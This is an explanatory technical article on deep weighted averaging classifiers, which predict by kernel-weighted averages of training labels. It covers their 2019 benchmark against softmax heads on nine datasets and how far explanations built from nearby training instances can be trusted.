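# Deep weighted averaging classifiers and explanation by weighted training instances

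## How a network can predict by averaging the labels of its training data

A deep weighted averaging classifier (DWAC) is a neural network that classifies inputs by averaging the labels of its training data. Every training instance contributes to the average, and instances closer to the new input in a vector space the network has learned get more weight. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019) named the method in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* and presented it at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. One of their concerns was that people find it hard to tell what an ordinary deep classifier bases a prediction on. Averaging makes this easier because the weights that produce the prediction can also be used to rank the training instances behind it.

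Predicting by averaging training labels is much older than deep learning. Two statisticians published the method in 1964 for a different purpose. Card and colleagues removed a layer from a deep network to use it, and they had to work around its well-known weakness.

### The softmax head

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a loan database, to one of a fixed list of classes. The training set is a collection of inputs with their correct labels, and a training procedure adjusts the function until its outputs mostly agree with those labels. In a deep network, the function is a long series of linear and non-linear transformations, written f(x). It turns an input x, which may consist of thousands of numbers, into a much shorter vector called an embedding. The embedding gives the input a position in a space, so one can measure the distance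 between two inputs.

Most networks finish with a softmax head, which Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, call the fully connected head. It holds a row of coefficients uₖ and a constant bₖ for each class k, and it computes one linear score per class:

sₖ = uₖ · f(x) + bₖ

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

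P(y = k | x) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two classes, scores of 2.0 and 1.5 give probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, and so do scores of 12.0 and 11.5.

These formulas contain no training instances. Training sets the coefficients through many thousands of small adjustments, each combining the effects of a batch of instances, and a single coefficient measures only how strongly one coordinate of f(x) raises or lowers one class's score. Deleting the training set after training would not change any prediction.

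People often explain a softmax prediction by finding the training inputs whose embeddings are nearest to that of the new input and treating them as the reason for the prediction. Card and colleagues point out that this is only an approximation, since the network maps the input directly to probabilities without using these neighbours. A more principled tool is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017. It estimates how the loss on one test input would change if a given training instance had more or less weight in training. Wang and Sabuncu note that the estimate assumes a strictly convex loss, and that later work has questioned how well it works in practice when this assumption fails.

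### The estimator of 1964

The alternative comes from regression, where the thing to predict is a number. Suppose one has n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and wants the average value of y at some new point x, without assuming that the relation is a straight line or any other particular shape. Nadaraya (1964), in *On Estimating Regression*, and Watson (1964), in *Smooth Regression Analysis*, independently proposed a weighted average of the observed values:

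m(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

Here K is the kernel, a function that is large when its two arguments are close and small when they are far apart.

The textbook chapter *Kernel regression estimation* gives a short derivation of the formula. The average of y at x equals the integral over y of y times the joint density of x and y, divided by the density of x alone. Both densities are unknown, so one estimates them by placing a small bump of probability on each observation and adding up the bumps. Integrating over y then reduces each observation's bump to its value yᵢ times the height of the bump at x. The width of the bumps in the y direction does not affect the result, which is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator.

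Moving from numbers to classes takes one change. Card and colleagues replace yᵢ by an indicator that equals 1 if instance i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise:

P(y = k | x) = Σᵢ 1(yᵢ = k) K(x, xᵢ) / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

The probability of a class is the share of the total weight that falls on training instances of that class. This is a proper probability because no weight is negative and the shares add up to one. Local linear regression, a related method that fits a weighted line around each new point, also has weights that sum to one, but some can be negative. An average of class labels could then fall below zero or above one. It would also be awkward to explain to a user that a training photograph contributed minus 4% of a prediction.

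The kernel turns a distance into a positive number, here called the *kernel weight*. The kernel width is a constant that sets how fast kernel weights fall with distance, and it affects the result far more than the exact shape of the kernel. A very wide kernel returns roughly the overall class frequencies, and a very narrow one copies the label of the nearest instance. Normalisation divides each kernel weight by the sum of all the kernel weights to give a *normalised weight*, which is the training instance's share of the prediction.

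Normalisation also discards the overall size of the kernel weights. If every training instance moved away from the new input so that all the weights shrank by the same factor, the normalised weights and the prediction would stay the same. The network can therefore make a confident prediction for an input unlike anything in the training data. For this reason, Card and colleagues also use the sum of the weights before normalisation in a separate score of how typical an input looks.

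The same algebra appears in transformers, the networks behind current language models. In *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation*, Fokoué (2026) writes the output of a single attention head as a Nadaraya-Watson estimator with an exponential kernel.

### Raw inputs have too many dimensions

The simplest approach, applying the estimator to the raw inputs and measuring distance pixel by pixel or word by word, works badly with more than a handful of input variables. Conn and Li (2017), in *An Oracle Property of The Nadaraya-Watson Kernel Estimator*, quote the classical result that, with p input variables and a well-chosen width, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(p+2)). Halving the error therefore takes 2^((p+2)/2) times as much data, a factor of about 2.8 with one variable and 64 with ten. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures that Card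 and colleagues used, has 784 pixels per picture, so the factor is about 2 × 10^118. The classical rate is a guarantee for a broad family of functions, and real pictures fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the last figure doesn't predict how much more data they would need. It does show that the guarantee is of no practical use with this many variables.

Part of the trouble is that points in a high-dimensional space tend to be about equally far apart. For points spread evenly over a sphere in 200 dimensions, the squared distances from any one point to the others typically differ from their average by only about 7%. A wide kernel then averages over nearly the whole dataset, while a narrow kernel picks out a few instances that are hardly nearer than the rest.

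Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model*, worked out how severe this problem is in such a setting. Their inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and the target function depends on only one direction, which should make it easy to learn. Using methods from statistical physics, they argue that the estimator returns the target function with its argument multiplied by a factor r between 0 and 1. However narrow the kernel, r cannot exceed √(1 − e^(−2α)), where α is the natural logarithm of the number of training points, divided by the dimension. One of their simulations used the absolute value as the target, with α = 0.1 and up to 200 dimensions, where this α corresponds to about 485 million training points. At this α, r is at most 0.43, so the predictions are less than half the true values. By the same formula, raising r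 to 0.9 in 200 dimensions would require about 10^72 points.

The paper contrasts plain averaging with kernel ridge regression, which also predicts with weighted sums of the training labels. Depending on the target function, kernel ridge regression may need a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the dimension. It achieves this by multiplying the labels by the inverse of a matrix of all pairwise similarities between training instances. The coefficient on each label then depends on every other training instance and is no longer a simple share that falls with distance. Plain averaging is easy to interpret partly because it skips this step.

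### What a learned embedding is meant to do

Card and colleagues keep the plain average and change the space in which it measures distance. The network computes an embedding h = W f(x) + b, exactly as it would for a softmax head, except that h no longer needs one entry per class and can have any length. The prediction is then

P(y = k | x) = Σᵢ 1(yᵢ = k) w(h, hᵢ) / Σⱼ w(h, hⱼ)

with the kernel weight

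w(h, hᵢ) = exp(−d² / (2σ))

where d is the ordinary Euclidean distance between h and hᵢ, and the sums run over the training set (over small batches while the network is still learning). Note that σ enters as it stands, whereas most textbooks write a Gaussian kernel with σ². Card and colleagues fix σ at 1/2 and leave the network to adapt. Little is lost by this, since a network that doubles all its embeddings produces the same weights as one that divides σ by four.

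Some theory suggests that learning the distance should help. Conn and Li study a linear version, in which a matrix stretches some directions of the input space, shrinks others and may ignore some entirely. Suppose the target depends on only m combinations of the p input variables. If one chooses the matrix by cross-validation, keeping the one that predicts best on held-out parts of the data, the error shrinks at a rate governed by m instead of p, apart from a logarithmic factor. If ten combinations of pixels were enough for the clothing pictures, halving the error would take roughly 64 times as much data, instead of the factor with 118 zeros.

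It is unclear how much of this carries over to a deep network. The theorem covers linear maps and the matrix that performs best in cross-validation, while a deep network applies a non-linear map and uses whatever weights gradient descent reaches. The proof does not guarantee that ten dimensions, or a hundred, are enough for a given dataset, so this has to be tested by experiment.

A learned embedding also changes which inputs count as close. Classical Nadaraya-Watson regression defines similarity by geometric distance between the inputs, without regard to the outcome, as Craig and Tibshirani (2025) observe in *Supervised learning pays attention*. A network trained on labels places inputs close together when they share features that help predict those labels. Two photographs may be neighbours because they show the same kind of shoe, or because both have the same grey border, which happens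 to correlate with the label. The weights look identical in either case. Card and colleagues concede more generally that it is still difficult to explain why their model weights the training instances as it does for a particular input.

### Six training instances

Suppose a training set has six instances, four of class A and two of class B, and the network has already computed their embeddings and that of a new input. With σ = 1/2, the denominator 2σ equals 1, so each kernel weight is exp(−d²).

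| Class | Squared distance d² | Kernel weight | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 | 0.819 | 0.355 |
| A | 0.7 | 0.497 | 0.216 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.449 | 0.195 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.407 | 0.177 |
| A | 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.036 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.050 | 0.022 |

Dividing the kernel weights by their sum, 2.303, gives the last column. The weights of the four A instances total 1.435, so class A gets a probability of 1.435 / 2.303, or about 0.62, and class B gets the remaining 0.38. The classifier predicts A, although the nearest training instance is labelled B and has about 36% of the total weight, far more than any other instance.

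Together, the three A instances at middling distance outweigh the nearest instance, which is labeled B. A user who saw only the nearest one or two instances would conclude that the answer should be B, but including the third changes the answer to A. The two farthest instances have little effect, and deleting both leaves the probability of A at 0.62. Deleting the nearest instance would raise it to 0.97.

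The *effective number of instances* measures how concentrated the weights are. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights. If all six weights were equal, their squares would add up to 1/6 and the effective number would be six. If one instance had all the weight, it would be one. Here the squares add up to about 0.244, so the effective number is about 4.1, and the prediction is about as concentrated as an average over four equally weighted instances. The measure does not depend on the labels, so it would still be about 4.1 if all six instances belonged to class A and the prediction were certain.

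A softmax head could have produced the same 0.62 from a score for A that exceeded the score for B by 0.50. The averaging classifier also provides a table from which a reader can recompute the probability by hand. The table fully accounts for the step from distances to probabilities, but it doesn't show why the network placed a B so close to the new input, or whether someone who reads the top rows would correctly understand how the classifier behaves. Another open question is how much accuracy, if any, a network loses when it must predict by averaging training labels. Six instances are also a poor guide to which ones dominate in a real training set of fifty thousand, where a prediction might rest on four instances or on most of a class, depending on the dimension of the embedding and the width of the kernel.

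## The 2019 classifier: construction, training and accuracy on nine datasets

Card and colleagues trained networks in pairs to measure how much accuracy a network loses by averaging labels. The networks in each pair have the same layers, training data and optimiser, and differ only in the last step, where one applies a softmax and the other, the DWAC, takes a weighted average of labels. Their accuracies are within 0.003 of each other on eight of the nine datasets, and the DWAC's is 0.014 lower on the ninth.

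### From the network to a prediction

DWAC keeps the softmax model's last linear layer, h = W f(x) + b, and uses its output as a position instead of a list of scores. Card and colleagues could have measured distances on f(x) directly, but they kept the layer to stay as close as possible to the softmax model. In the main comparison, h has one entry per class, so both models have the same number of parameters. On a two-class problem, DWAC therefore maps every training instance to a point in a plane.

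After training, the network embeds every training instance once, and these embeddings stay fixed. The model classifies a new input by embedding it and taking the weighted average of the training labels. It has no learned parameters after W and b, so training only changes where the instances lie in the embedding space.

Card and colleagues assume that f(x) is a high-capacity network that can adapt to the fixed kernel width of 1/2. Rescaling the embeddings is easy, but shaping the space so that the same kernel works for both dense and scattered classes takes more capacity. The assumption is reasonable for the image models in the comparison, but much less so for the tabular models, which are tiny.

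### Training on minibatches

Each training step changes the network's parameters, and this moves the embedding of every training instance. An exact loss would therefore require embedding the whole training set again at every step. Card and colleagues avoid this with an approximation. In each epoch (one pass through the training data) they shuffle the instances, cut them into minibatches of size B, and let the members of a batch predict one another's labels. For instance j, the estimated probability of its correct label is

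P̂ⱼ = Σᵢ 1(yᵢ = yⱼ) w(hⱼ, hᵢ) / Σᵢ w(hⱼ, hᵢ)

where both sums run over every member of the batch except j itself. The loss is the average of −log P̂ⱼ over the batch. It is close kin to the objective of neighbourhood components analysis, a method from 2004 for learning distances.

Instance j must be excluded from its own prediction. Its distance to itself is zero, so its kernel weight would be exp(0) = 1, the largest possible value. If a batch had 128 members and every squared distance between them were at least 20, the other 127 kernel weights would add up to less than 0.0000003, and each instance's own label would get a predicted probability of almost one. The training loss would then be almost zero for any labels, even random ones, and the network could achieve this just by making W larger. On new inputs, such a classifier would assign the label of the nearest training instance, in a space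 that training had not organized by label.

When the instance is left out of its own prediction, spreading the embeddings apart does not in itself lower the loss, because the prediction depends only on the ratios between the remaining weights. When distances are very large, nearly all the weight falls on the nearest other member of the batch, and the loss is very high if that member belongs to another class.

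The gradient gives a more exact picture of what training does. Write aᵢ for the normalised weight of batch member i and p for the probability of the correct label. With σ = 1/2, the derivative of the loss with respect to the squared distance between j and i is

- aᵢ(1 − p)/p if i has the same label as j
- −aᵢ if it has a different label

Gradient descent therefore shortens distances within a class and lengthens distances between classes, with the strongest effect on the instances that already have the most weight. In the earlier example with six training instances, suppose that the middle input is itself a training instance of class A and that all seven share a batch. The correct label has a probability of 0.62. The derivative is −0.355 for the B at squared distance 0.2, +0.131 for the nearest A, and only −0.022 for the B at squared distance 3.0, so most of the correction goes to the B that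 is too close, and the distant B hardly moves.

When predictions are made from a batch instead of the full training set, the batch may contain no other member of an instance's class. The numerator is then zero and the loss infinite, so an implementation has to skip such instances or add a small constant. With batches of 128 and equally common classes, this happens to about one instance in 700 if there are 20 classes, and to 88% of instances if there are 1,000. None of the nine datasets has more than 20 classes, so the experiments did not face this problem on a large scale, but it would have to be solved before training with the same loss on a dataset like ImageNet.

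A related difficulty is that training batches often contain no close matches for a rare kind of instance. If a picture has 50 close matches in a training set of 50,000, a batch of 128 will contain about 0.13 of them on average, and about seven batches in eight will contain none. Placing the picture near its matches therefore does little to reduce the training loss, and placing it near the rest of its class does more. At prediction time, all 50 matches are present and can dominate the average.

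The logarithm adds to this pressure because it penalises unstable predictions. If one batch gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the next gives it 0.1, the average loss is 1.20, whereas a steady 0.5 would give a loss of 0.69. Training thus favours embeddings in which any random batch of instances gives the right answer, which probably means compact and well-separated classes. Larger batches should weaken the effect. Card and colleagues report no test of batch size, so it is unclear how much the approximation reduces accuracy, if at all.

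### What the average costs to compute

For a minibatch of B instances, the weighted average takes a number of operations proportional to B²h, where h now stands for the length of the embedding. The last layer of a softmax model takes a number proportional to Bhc, where c is the number of classes. With ten classes and a batch of 128, the weighted average takes about 13 times as many operations as the softmax layer, but both take few compared with the rest of the network. The network that Card and colleagues used for Fashion-MNIST needs about 12 million multiplications to embed one picture, or 1.5 billion for a batch of 128, while computing all the distances within the batch takes about 164,000.

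Validation slows training down. After each epoch, Card and colleagues estimated performance on held-out data to decide when to stop, and using the full average for this meant embedding the entire training set again. They expected training to take at most about twice as long as for a softmax model. In practice, an epoch took about 50% longer, and the number of epochs was similar.

Prediction requires the stored embeddings but not the original inputs, which are needed only if a user wants to see the training examples behind a prediction. For Fashion-MNIST, the embeddings are 54,000 vectors of ten numbers each, or about 2 megabytes in total. Comparing a new picture with all of them takes 540,000 multiplications, which adds less than 5% to the computation needed to embed it.

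When the network is small and there are many training instances, the averaging step takes most of the computation. On Covertype, a dataset of forest plots, embedding an input takes only about 2,000 multiplications, while computing its distances to some 470,000 stored instances takes 3.3 million, some 1,600 times as many. This is still trivial for a modern computer, but unlike the computation for a softmax prediction, it grows in proportion to the training set.

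### The comparison with softmax

Three of the nine datasets are tabular. Adult Income is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, Covertype to predict which of seven kinds of forest covers a plot of land, and Lending Club to predict whether a loan is in good standing. The two image datasets are Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The four text datasets are IMDB (film reviews), Subjectivity (sentences from film reviews, labelled subjective or objective), Stack Overflow (question titles from the programming site, in 20 categories) and Amazon (reviews of beauty products, with one to five stars).

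Card and colleagues chose a network to suit each type of data:

- For tables, a perceptron with two hidden layers of 32 and 8 units.
- For Fashion-MNIST, two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 128 units.
- For CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers.
- For text, a shallow convolutional network with attention, which starts from ready-made word vectors and which other researchers had designed for coding medical records.

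"Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers" uses the standard test set where one exists and a random tenth of the data elsewhere. It sets aside a random tenth of the remaining data for early stopping and repeats this split five times, using the same splits for both models. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over the five trials.

| Dataset | Classes | Instances | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, DWAC | Calibration error, softmax | Calibration error, DWAC |
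|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 2 | 45,000 | 0.851 ± 0.002 | 0.850 ± 0.002 | 0.012 ± 0.006 | 0.018 ± 0.002 |
| Covertype | 7 | 581,000 | 0.774 ± 0.003 | 0.760 ± 0.001 | 0.005 ± 0.001 | 0.010 ± 0.001 |
| Lending Club | 2 | 626,000 | 0.956 ± 0.001 | 0.955 ± 0.001 | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.014 ± 0.001 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 0.928 ± 0.002 | 0.927 ± 0.002 | 0.006 ± 0.001 | 0.003 ± 0.001 |
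| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 60,000 | 0.898 ± 0.004 | 0.897 ± 0.009 | 0.011 ± 0.001 | 0.009 ± 0.002 |
| Subjectivity | 2 | 10,000 | 0.948 ± 0.002 | 0.946 ± 0.004 | 0.020 ± 0.006 | 0.023 ± 0.006 |
| Stack Overflow | 20 | 20,000 | 0.869 ± 0.005 | 0.866 ± 0.008 | 0.009 ± 0.001 | 0.010 ± 0.001 |
| IMDB | 2 | 50,000 | 0.905 ± 0.002 | 0.904 ± 0.001 | 0.029 ± 0.006 | 0.024 ± 0.010 |
| Amazon | 5 | 190,000 | 0.740 ± 0.002 | 0.738 ± 0.002 | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 0.004 ± 0.001 |

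DWAC is the less accurate model on all nine datasets. Card and colleagues call the accuracies indistinguishable everywhere except on Covertype, which is fair for each dataset taken separately, since the other eight gaps are between 0.001 and 0.003 and the standard deviations are about as large or larger. But if the two models were equally good on those eight datasets, the chance of DWAC being behind on all of them would be 1 in 256. There is probably a small loss in accuracy, then, but the average gap on the eight is only about 0.15 percentage points, which would matter in few applications.

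The loss of accuracy on Covertype is several times the standard deviations and amounts to some 800 additional mistakes on a test set of about 58,000 plots. Card and colleagues do not explain it. One possible cause is the small network, which has only about 2,100 parameters on this dataset, whereas fixing the kernel width assumes a high-capacity network. But the networks for the other two tabular datasets are nearly as small, and the two heads match in accuracy on those. Training both heads on Covertype with progressively wider networks would be an easy test.

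Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, predictions with a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Card and colleagues measured calibration error by sorting the predictions into bins and averaging the gap between predicted probability and actual frequency. DWAC's error is higher than the softmax model's on all three tabular sets, and twice as high on Covertype and Lending Club. It is lower on both image sets, and half as high on Fashion-MNIST. On text, DWAC halves the error for the Amazon reviews, and the other three differences are within the noise. The use of a two-dimensional embedding on Adult Income and Lending Club can't fully explain the poor tabular results, because the embeddings for Subjectivity and IMDB also have two dimensions.

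All of these errors are small. The largest, 0.029 for the softmax model on IMDB, means that the probabilities are off by about three percentage points on average, so neither head had much room to improve on the other. Networks of this kind are often much further off. Wang and Sabuncu, using a similar measure, found an error of 15 percentage points for a softmax head with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

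### How far the result reaches

The experiments support the fairly narrow claim that replacing the softmax with a weighted average reduces accuracy very little in small or medium-sized networks with at most 20 classes. Card and colleagues wanted to show that the change works across many architectures, and the range of data types supports this. They say explicitly that they were not aiming for state-of-the-art results. The abstract's claim that nothing is lost in accuracy or calibration is slightly too strong, given the results on Covertype and Lending Club.

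The comparison also depends on how well the baselines were trained. The softmax version of ResNet-18 reached 89.8% on CIFAR-10, which Card and colleagues acknowledge is somewhat below the published figures for that network. They suggest their fixed learning rate as a possible cause. A training recipe that limits both heads can make them look equal. A better one might raise both accuracies by the same amount, or it might favour the softmax head, because researchers developed most such recipes for it. Results from 2018 networks are also weak evidence about large pretrained ones, where the embedding exists before anyone chooses a head.

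Card and colleagues also did not test whether training DWAC with the same kind of average that it uses to predict makes it more accurate. They could have compared DWAC with a network trained with a softmax, which is then removed so that predictions come from averaging training labels in the space the network has learned. Papernot and McDaniel had proposed a similar method in 2018, using a vote among nearest neighbours and distances from all the layers of the network. Card and colleagues explain that DWAC differs from this method in how it is trained.

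### Replications and later relatives

Card, Zhang and Smith released code that trains both the softmax model and DWAC on images, tables and text, and that downloads and prepares most of the datasets automatically. This makes replication easier than usual, although the code was written for an early version of PyTorch (0.4) and would probably need some updating. No independent rerun of the nine-dataset comparison appears to have been published, so the figures in the table rest on one group's experiments. The outside evidence comes from models that are similar to DWAC but not identical to it.

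The closest method to the 2019 classifier is the Nadaraya-Watson head of Wang and Sabuncu, which also averages labels in a learned embedding but uses a slightly different kernel. Their datasets have 100 classes or more, well beyond the range that Card and colleagues covered. To avoid missing classes, they draw a separate support set for training and require it to include the class of the instance to predict. With DenseNet-121, a deeper image network, the error on CIFAR-100 was 24.8% when they averaged over the full training set and 24.2% with a softmax head, with standard deviations of about 0.9. Softmax was slightly more accurate, but the difference was within the noise, as in the 2019 results.

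*Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) provides some evidence that the network does not have to be trained with the weighted average. Su, Li and Lease fine-tuned three language models in the usual way (BART-large, DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large), extracted the embeddings from the second-to-last layer, and gave them to simple classifiers such as a vote among the k nearest training examples or a decision tree. The tasks were to detect toxic language and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Depending on the dataset, between 12% and 27% of the comparisons with the original model showed a statistically significant difference, and in some of those the simple classifier did better. For networks of this size, ordinary training thus seems to produce embeddings in which nearby examples mostly share a label.

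Su and colleagues also tried embeddings from four large language models that they had not fine-tuned, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The simple classifiers strongly outperformed the language models' own answers. This is weaker evidence about the choice of head, since the simple classifiers had labelled examples of the task and the language models had no training on it. The experiments with fine-tuned models don't settle the matter for DWAC either, because they used a vote among a fixed number of neighbours, while DWAC uses a distance-weighted average over the whole training set. Neither group ran a direct test, which would apply both treatments to one network.

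*Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2025) extends a more distantly related model that also predicts by adding up the contributions of stored training cases. Each case has a learned radius within which it becomes active and a learned weight for its class, so its contribution no longer depends on distance alone. The model compares an input with only a sample of cases from each class, which limits the computation needed on large datasets. On a set of 1,797 handwritten digits, its accuracy was 98.6%, against 98.3% for an ordinary network. On Balance, a table of 625 instances with four features, it reached 95.2%, against 99.4% for the network. These figures are probably slightly too high for both models, because Ye and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the test data no longer improved. They explain that the smaller datasets had too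 few instances for a separate validation set.

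## What the 2019 classifier's explanations show

A DWAC gives up a little accuracy to explain each prediction with training instances and their weights. The complete explanation lists every training instance with its label and weight, which is enough to recompute the predicted probabilities exactly. For a Fashion-MNIST image, this list has 54,000 rows, too many to read, so Card and colleagues also offer a short explanation that lists only the k nearest instances. In their printed examples, k is between three and five.

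An explanation that shows only a few training instances is an approximation, and its quality depends on the instances it leaves out. Card and colleagues expect a handful of neighbours to explain reasonably well why the model chose a label, but they don't expect them to give a well-calibrated probability.

### Boots, trousers and programming questions

"Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers" gives the example of a Fashion-MNIST picture of a boot. The four nearest training pictures are also boots, with weights of 0.972, 0.970, 0.966 and 0.960. These must be kernel weights before normalisation, since normalised weights would sum to 1 across the whole training set. With σ = 1/2, a kernel weight w corresponds to a distance of √(−ln w), so the four boots are between 0.17 and 0.20 away from the new picture.

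The contrasting example is a pair of wide-legged trousers. The prediction is correct and the nearest training pictures look similar, but their weights are only 0.268, 0.227, 0.187 and 0.154, corresponding to distances of 1.15 to 1.37. Most trousers in the dataset have narrow legs, and Card and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to place wide-legged ones less well. Training on small batches may be part of the reason, because a rare picture is seldom in the same batch as its closest matches. Card and colleagues advise scepticism about such a prediction, which would have been mistaken here, but one example does not show how often that happens.

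The text examples are question titles from Stack Overflow. For a question about a dynamic menu item in Drupal, a system for building websites, the three nearest neighbours all contain the word "Drupal", and each has a kernel weight of 0.994. Many questions in this dataset are nearly trivial to classify because the title contains the label, as this one does.

The harder question is about saving data from an editable part of a web page, and its correct label is Ajax, a technique for updating a page without reloading it. The nearest training question, labelled Matlab, is about passing data from a workspace to a function and has a weight of 0.214. The next two are labelled Apache (0.133) and Excel (0.130). Two of the three neighbours share the word "data" with the new question, which may be the only reason they are close to it.

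This list is useful for seeing that the training set offers little support for any answer, but a reader can't work out from it what the answer was. The Matlab question leads the list, but about 16,000 other training questions also contribute, each with a weight of up to 0.130. Two Ajax questions with weights of 0.12 would together outweigh it.

### Two people in Adult Income

The fullest example, in the supplement to the 2019 paper, concerns two people from the Adult Income dataset. Both are about 30, left education after high school and work in the private sector. DWAC predicts an income of at most $50,000 for one, a transport worker, and a higher income for the other, whose census category is "handlers-cleaners". It gives both predictions a high probability, and all five of each person's nearest neighbours have the predicted label.

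| | Kernel weight | Age | Sex | Occupation | Capital gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transport worker** | | 31 | Male | Transport | 0 |
| Neighbour 1 | 0.999 | 31 | Male | Transport | 0 |
| Neighbour 2 | 0.999 | 30 | Male | Craft and repair | 0 |
| Neighbour 3 | 0.999 | 29 | Male | Protective service | 0 |
| Neighbour 4 | 0.999 | 30 | Male | Transport | 0 |
| Neighbour 5 | 0.999 | 44 | Female | Clerical | 0 |
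| **Cleaner** | | 30 | Female | Handlers-cleaners | 99,999 |
| Neighbour 1 | 0.883 | 55 | Female | Craft and repair | 99,999 |
| Neighbour 2 | 0.816 | 30 | Male | Craft and repair | 99,999 |
| Neighbour 3 | 0.695 | 56 | Female | Clerical | 99,999 |
| Neighbour 4 | 0.608 | 22 | Male | Sales | 99,999 |
| Neighbour 5 | 0.460 | 33 | Female | Clerical | 99,999 |

The transport worker's first neighbour looks like an excellent match, a man of the same age with the same schooling and the same kind of job. The fifth is a separated woman of 44 who does clerical work. These comparisons look very different to a human reader, but their weights are equal to three decimal places. The order of the list therefore carries almost no information, and a network trained from another random start would probably produce a different set of five.

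The list also doesn't show how many other people would round to 0.999, which could be a handful or several thousand. For this dataset, the network reduces 103 input features to a point in only two dimensions, so people with an obvious answer may well cluster together. If they do, the five neighbours are a more or less arbitrary sample from that cluster.

The order of the neighbours does mean something for the cleaner, since the nearest has almost twice the weight of the fifth. The five are between 22 and 56 years old and include both men and women. They all share her capital gain of 99,999, which is almost certainly a ceiling on the recorded value rather than an exact amount. The capital gain is very likely why the network placed these six people close together, but a reader has to infer this from their features, because the weights would have been the same if the network had matched them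 on something else.

One can test such an inference by changing the input. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) did this for text in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*. They trained ordinary networks, then replaced the softmax with a vote among neighbours. They took the 75 nearest training examples at each layer and computed the share that had the predicted label, which they call conformity. Then they deleted one word at a time and recorded how far conformity fell. On sentences from film reviews, about 20 words long on average, this method picked out 3.65 words per sentence. Tracking the softmax probability picked out 5.79, many of them irrelevant. Fewer words are not necessarily better, and Wallace and colleagues concede that their method sometimes highlights nothing when a review expresses the same opinion several times.

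The method was also good at exposing shortcuts. In a well-known dataset of sentence pairs, a negation in the second sentence often indicates a contradiction because of how people wrote the sentences. When "no" appeared in a contradiction, its average importance rank was 2.5 by conformity and 5.7 by softmax probability. The equivalent test for the cleaner would be to set her capital gains to zero and see where the network places her. Card and colleagues report no such test. For text, they suggest looking at their base network's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each word.

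A check that takes less work is to measure, one feature at a time, how far the neighbours are from the new input. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) did this for 154 patients in a diabetes dataset in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*. Their model, KernelICL, puts an averaging head on a pretrained network that can classify a new table without further training on it. They found each patient's five nearest neighbours in the learned embedding and in the raw data. For the neighbours found in the embedding, the average distance in blood glucose was 0.59 times the average over all features, compared with 1.21 times for those found in the raw data. This is reassuring, because glucose is one of the main risk factors for diabetes. For the cleaner, the same calculation would pick out capital gains, where her distance from all five neighbours is zero. The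 check can still mislead, because a feature that is merely correlated with the important one will also show small distances.

### What normalised weights hide

These examples all use kernel weights and would look quite different with normalised ones. Dividing each of the four weights by their sum, separately for the boot and the trousers, would give the boot's neighbours about 0.25 each and the trousers' neighbours 0.32, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.18. The nearest pair of trousers would then appear to be a stronger reason than the nearest boot, although it is nearly seven times as far away.

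Adding a constant c to every squared distance multiplies every kernel weight by exp(−c), a common factor that normalisation removes. In the example with six training instances, adding 10 to each squared distance would reduce the nearest instance's kernel weight from 0.819 to about 0.00004 but leave the probability of class A at 0.62.

Wallace and colleagues' conformity measure has the same weakness, because an input always has 75 nearest neighbours, however far away they are. Wallace and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring agreement at every layer of the network, which is less likely for a strange input.

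Kernel weights are also incomplete, because they don't show how much of the prediction an instance accounts for. If all 5,400 boots in the training set were about as close to the new picture as the four in the list, each would contribute roughly 0.02% of the total, so an instance with a kernel weight of 0.972 would hardly affect the prediction. The explanation could easily print both the kernel weight, which users need to judge closeness, and the normalised weight, which they need to judge influence.

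### When the label is settled

How many neighbours would a list need before the rest of the training set could no longer change the predicted label? Card and colleagues describe this threshold in words, and it is simple to derive. Go through the training instances from nearest to farthest and add up the normalised weights by class. At any stage, let S₁ be the total for the leading class, S₂ the total for the runner-up, and R the weight not yet counted. The worst case for the leader is that all of the remaining weight belongs to the runner-up. The label is therefore settled once

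S₁ − S₂ > R

From that point on, the labels of the remaining instances cannot change the predicted class. While the margin is smaller than R, some choice of those labels would change the prediction.

For the six training instances the count goes as follows.

| Instances counted | Total for A | Total for B | Margin | Not yet counted | Leader | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.64 | B | No |
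| 2 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.43 | B | No |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.23 | A | No |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.06 | A | Yes |

The four nearest instances are enough to determine the label. The nearest one alone gives the wrong class. The first three together give the right class, but a reader could not yet rule out that the remaining instances would reverse the result.

Under this condition, a label is never settled before the list covers more than half of the total weight, because the margin can't be larger than the weight counted so far. Short lists are therefore least complete where the support is best. If all 5,400 boots lie at about the same distance from the new boot and other classes contribute almost nothing, it takes about 2,700 of them to settle even this clear label.

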